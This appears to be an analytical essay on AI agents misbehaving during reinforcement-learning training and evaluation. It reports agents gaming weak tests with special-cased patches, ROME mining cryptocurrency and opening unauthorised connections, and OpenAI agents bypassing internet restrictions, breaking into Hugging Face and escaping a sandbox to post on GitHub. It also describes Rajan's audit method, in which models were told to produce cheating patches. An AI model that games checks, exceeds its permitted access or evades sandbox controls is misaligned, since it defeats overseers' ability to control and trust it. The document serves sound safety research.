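*MACO-RL* also includes a case in which an agent kept to its permissions. The task was to evaluate server vendors, and the user had limited the agent to evaluation and analysis. A checkpoint from step 20 found a company rule about archiving evaluations, took it as permission, and submitted a report to the finance system. A checkpoint from step 200 noticed that nobody had asked for the submission and saved the report locally. The grader passed only the second attempt, which respected the limit. The researchers deliberately paired an early failure with a late success, so the example doesn't establish a trend.

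### An audit of coding environments

An environment without leaks can still reward wrong solutions if its tests are too weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this is possible. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark rather than a training set, though its tasks have the same form as many training tasks.

The audit worked as follows:

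1. A model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. It proposed up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem.
2. Rajan ran the patches in the task's own container to see which ones passed.
3. A program compared each passing patch with the correct fix, to remove disguised copies.
4. Another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if some passing patch gave a different result from the correct fix.

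With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks had a passing patch. On three of them the only passing patches were the correct fix itself, which left 11 hackable tasks out of 49. A stronger attacker found many more:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

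The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The bottom row is closest to training, where the model doesn't see the correct fix. But the attackers were told to cheat, so even that row shows what the tests allow rather than what a model would learn to do.

Rajan examined released training data to measure what tests had actually rewarded. One set contained successful SWE-smith rollouts that developers had used to fine-tune an open coding agent. Rajan checked 873 rollouts whose patches were not identical to the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes and the other differences to be harmless or unclear. One of the wrong patches contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked.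 In a second set, from R2E-Gym, the rate of wrong fixes was 5.4%. No person labelled these cases, and a second model reviewer put the SWE-smith rate higher.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* also used SWE-smith as its control, to represent ordinary bug fixing. SWE-smith's tests evidently reward some wrong fixes too, so the control was imperfect. That makes the low cheating rate after training on it slightly more reassuring, although a wrong fix can also be an honest mistake.

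The audit does not count copied solutions, because a copy of the real fix behaves correctly. Xiaomi's cases therefore hardly overlap with Rajan's, and an environment can have either problem or both.

Weak tests are also hard to repair automatically. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one version of the procedure, a model judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* guards against rejecting correct fixes by requiring that known good solutions still pass.

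### ROME and the cryptocurrency miner

Copied fixes and special cases both raise the score, but *Let It Flow*, the report on the open model ROME, describes behaviour with no obvious connection to the score. The team trained ROME on Alibaba Cloud, mainly on software tasks.

The cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

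In the most striking case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts asked for neither behaviour, and the team says the tasks required neither. It calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning.

The phrase combines two ideas that the formal theory separates, because a side effect does not increase the reward. Mined coins can't make a test pass, and mining takes processing power away from other work. If mining earned no task reward, the reward did not directly select for it.

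It is less clear whether the outside connection and the attempts to reach the internal network raised the score. The team states that the connection wasn't required, but another machine might hold information that helps with the task, such as a published fix, so access to it could still have raised the score. The team could check this by comparing the rewards of those episodes with the rewards of other attempts at the same tasks.

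### Rival explanations for the mining

One possibility is **accidental reinforcement**, in which useless commands spread because they appear in successful rollouts. *MACO-RL* reports that a lenient grader in its office tasks gave full reward to a rollout in which the software had rejected 90 badly formed tool calls. Two steps later, all 256 office rollouts used for training contained such errors. A small penalty for each error solved the problem only temporarily. Training became stable only after the researchers also shortened the episodes and ended any episode with zero reward at its first malformed call.

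The same process could have made mining more common in ROME. If so, mining should have become more frequent as training continued, but the team describes intermittent alerts with no clear pattern over time. The alerts are only a rough guide to frequency, since the firewall may have missed some episodes.

Earlier training could also be responsible. Before reinforcement learning, ROME learned from many rollouts by other models, and its developers drew some tasks from terminal sessions on developer forums. System administrators routinely open remote connections, and mining, though less routine, is often described on the web. A model that samples varied actions over many episodes may occasionally do either without being rewarded for it.

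Something in the environment, such as malicious code in a software project, may have started the mining. An agent that installs or runs such code can start a miner without choosing to mine. The logs would still show the agent taking the step that led to the traffic. The team wrote that the agent "proactively" initiated the steps, which counts against this explanation, but the account does not include the commands or the agent's reasoning.

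One explanation is that ROME had **learned to value resources** for their own sake, which is the strongest of the three claims about what a model can learn from such training. If so, we would expect the agent to seek resources in other ways too, and to keep or use what it gained. The account contains no evidence of either, and no information about whether the agent could have spent the coins.

The model responsible was probably ROME, because the team matched the alerts to records of reinforcement learning. There is some doubt because the incident appears in a section on preparing training data, and the team generated some of that data by running other models on the tasks.

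The account lacks a comparison run. The team could have run the model from before reinforcement learning on the same tasks, equally often, without updating its weights. If this frozen copy had mined at the same rate, reinforcement learning would not be the cause. If only the trained copy had mined, a further run with the same tasks but random rewards would show whether rewarding success on the tasks mattered. The account omits the number of incidents and the rewards, so readers can't make even a rough version of this comparison.

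The team instead built safety data. It grouped the problems under security, controllability and trustworthiness, and collected, bought or generated scenarios for each. An automated system planted hazards in the prompts, project files or tools of otherwise ordinary tasks. One code-editing task, for example, steers the agent towards changing protected system files. The team then produced safe solutions to these tasks for later training. Such data could reduce unsafe behaviour whatever its cause, so even a clear improvement would not show why ROME had mined cryptocurrency.

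### OpenAI's training incidents

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. The Press Trust of India reported this, based on OpenAI's account, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. It also paused any other training, testing or use of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

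Asking a chatbot could plausibly have raised the agent's score, much like opening the directory of solutions in the hypothetical two-step task. If rollouts in which the chatbot replied succeeded more often, training would have reinforced the query and the steps that made it possible. A single query does not show that this had happened, since it could have been the agent's first attempt.

In an earlier incident, a message board emerged among OpenAI's agents over May and June 2026, even though OpenAI says that agents should be isolated from one another in most settings. OpenAI also says it runs them in isolated virtual computers, without internet access for some tasks.

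An agent that reads a useful message on a message board may solve its task and earn more reward, but posting one helps other agents and gains the writer nothing unless a reply arrives before its own episode ends. Under GRPO, the writer could even lose, because helping another attempt at the same task raises the group's average reward. Ordinary training updates should therefore teach agents to look for messages more readily than to leave them, and the same should hold for anything left behind in a reused container. If agents still posted more and more, they might have been getting replies in time, or they might already have had a habit of cooperating from tasks in which OpenAI let them delegate work to each other.

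### Incidents during evaluation

Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened while developers or outside testers were evaluating models. Evaluations don't update a model's weights, so these incidents show how trained models behave, but not what their training rewarded.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated independently in August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Knowing how the scorer worked could have helped them score well, so the behaviour is consistent with pursuing the score. According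 to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed similar behaviour in its own tests. The task was to get into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI writes that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used outside accounts and services without authorisation while looking for a way in. This would have helped the model's score if it had worked. The institute found the actions in its run records. The agents had internet access but no explicit rules about how to use it, which the institute considers a possible cause. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

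In a coding evaluation, an OpenAI model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement. It had been told to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. According to the newsletter thezvi, which draws on OpenAI's description, the model got around its sandbox's restrictions to post them on GitHub. The improvement didn't depend on publication, so posting it probably completed what the model took to be the task without raising its score. It is unclear how OpenAI first noticed the post.

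Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped its sandbox after the developer told it to try, and then emailed a researcher. Because the model was following instructions, its escape is evidence of ability but not much help in judging whether it would seek access by itself.

### Who notices, and out of how many

The incidents a developer can report depend on how it detects them. ROME's firewall could detect unusual network traffic, but not an agent reading a confidential file inside its sandbox. Xiaomi's grader checks for leaked answers, so it would be less likely to flag an agent that sought extra permissions and then solved the task honestly. Developers therefore probably under-report access-seeking that doesn't show up in the score or the network traffic.

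Developers also choose what to publish. A company may keep an embarrassing incident private, or publicise a strange one and leave out thousands of dull ones. Xiaomi's paper and *MACO-RL* both describe cheating while presenting fixes for it, which gives the developers a reason to include problems they could solve. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents wrote thousands of messages through an outside website, apparently without compromising it. OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing unexpected behaviour, especially when it falls short of a conventional security breach, and that it was working on a disclosure framework.

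Incidents are also hard to interpret without the total number of episodes. Ten mining episodes in 10,000 would be a serious sign that something had made mining likely. If the ten came from 10 million episodes, the rate would be one in a million. At Xiaomi's scale, behaviour that rare would turn up about once every 40 training steps, even if training did nothing to encourage it.

Developers can supply much of the missing information without running new experiments. *MACO-RL* uses only two percentages to show that rollouts with copied solutions earned reward more often. ROME's developers already matched their firewall alerts to individual episodes, so they could publish the same two percentages for mining and for outside connections, separately for the beginning and end of training.
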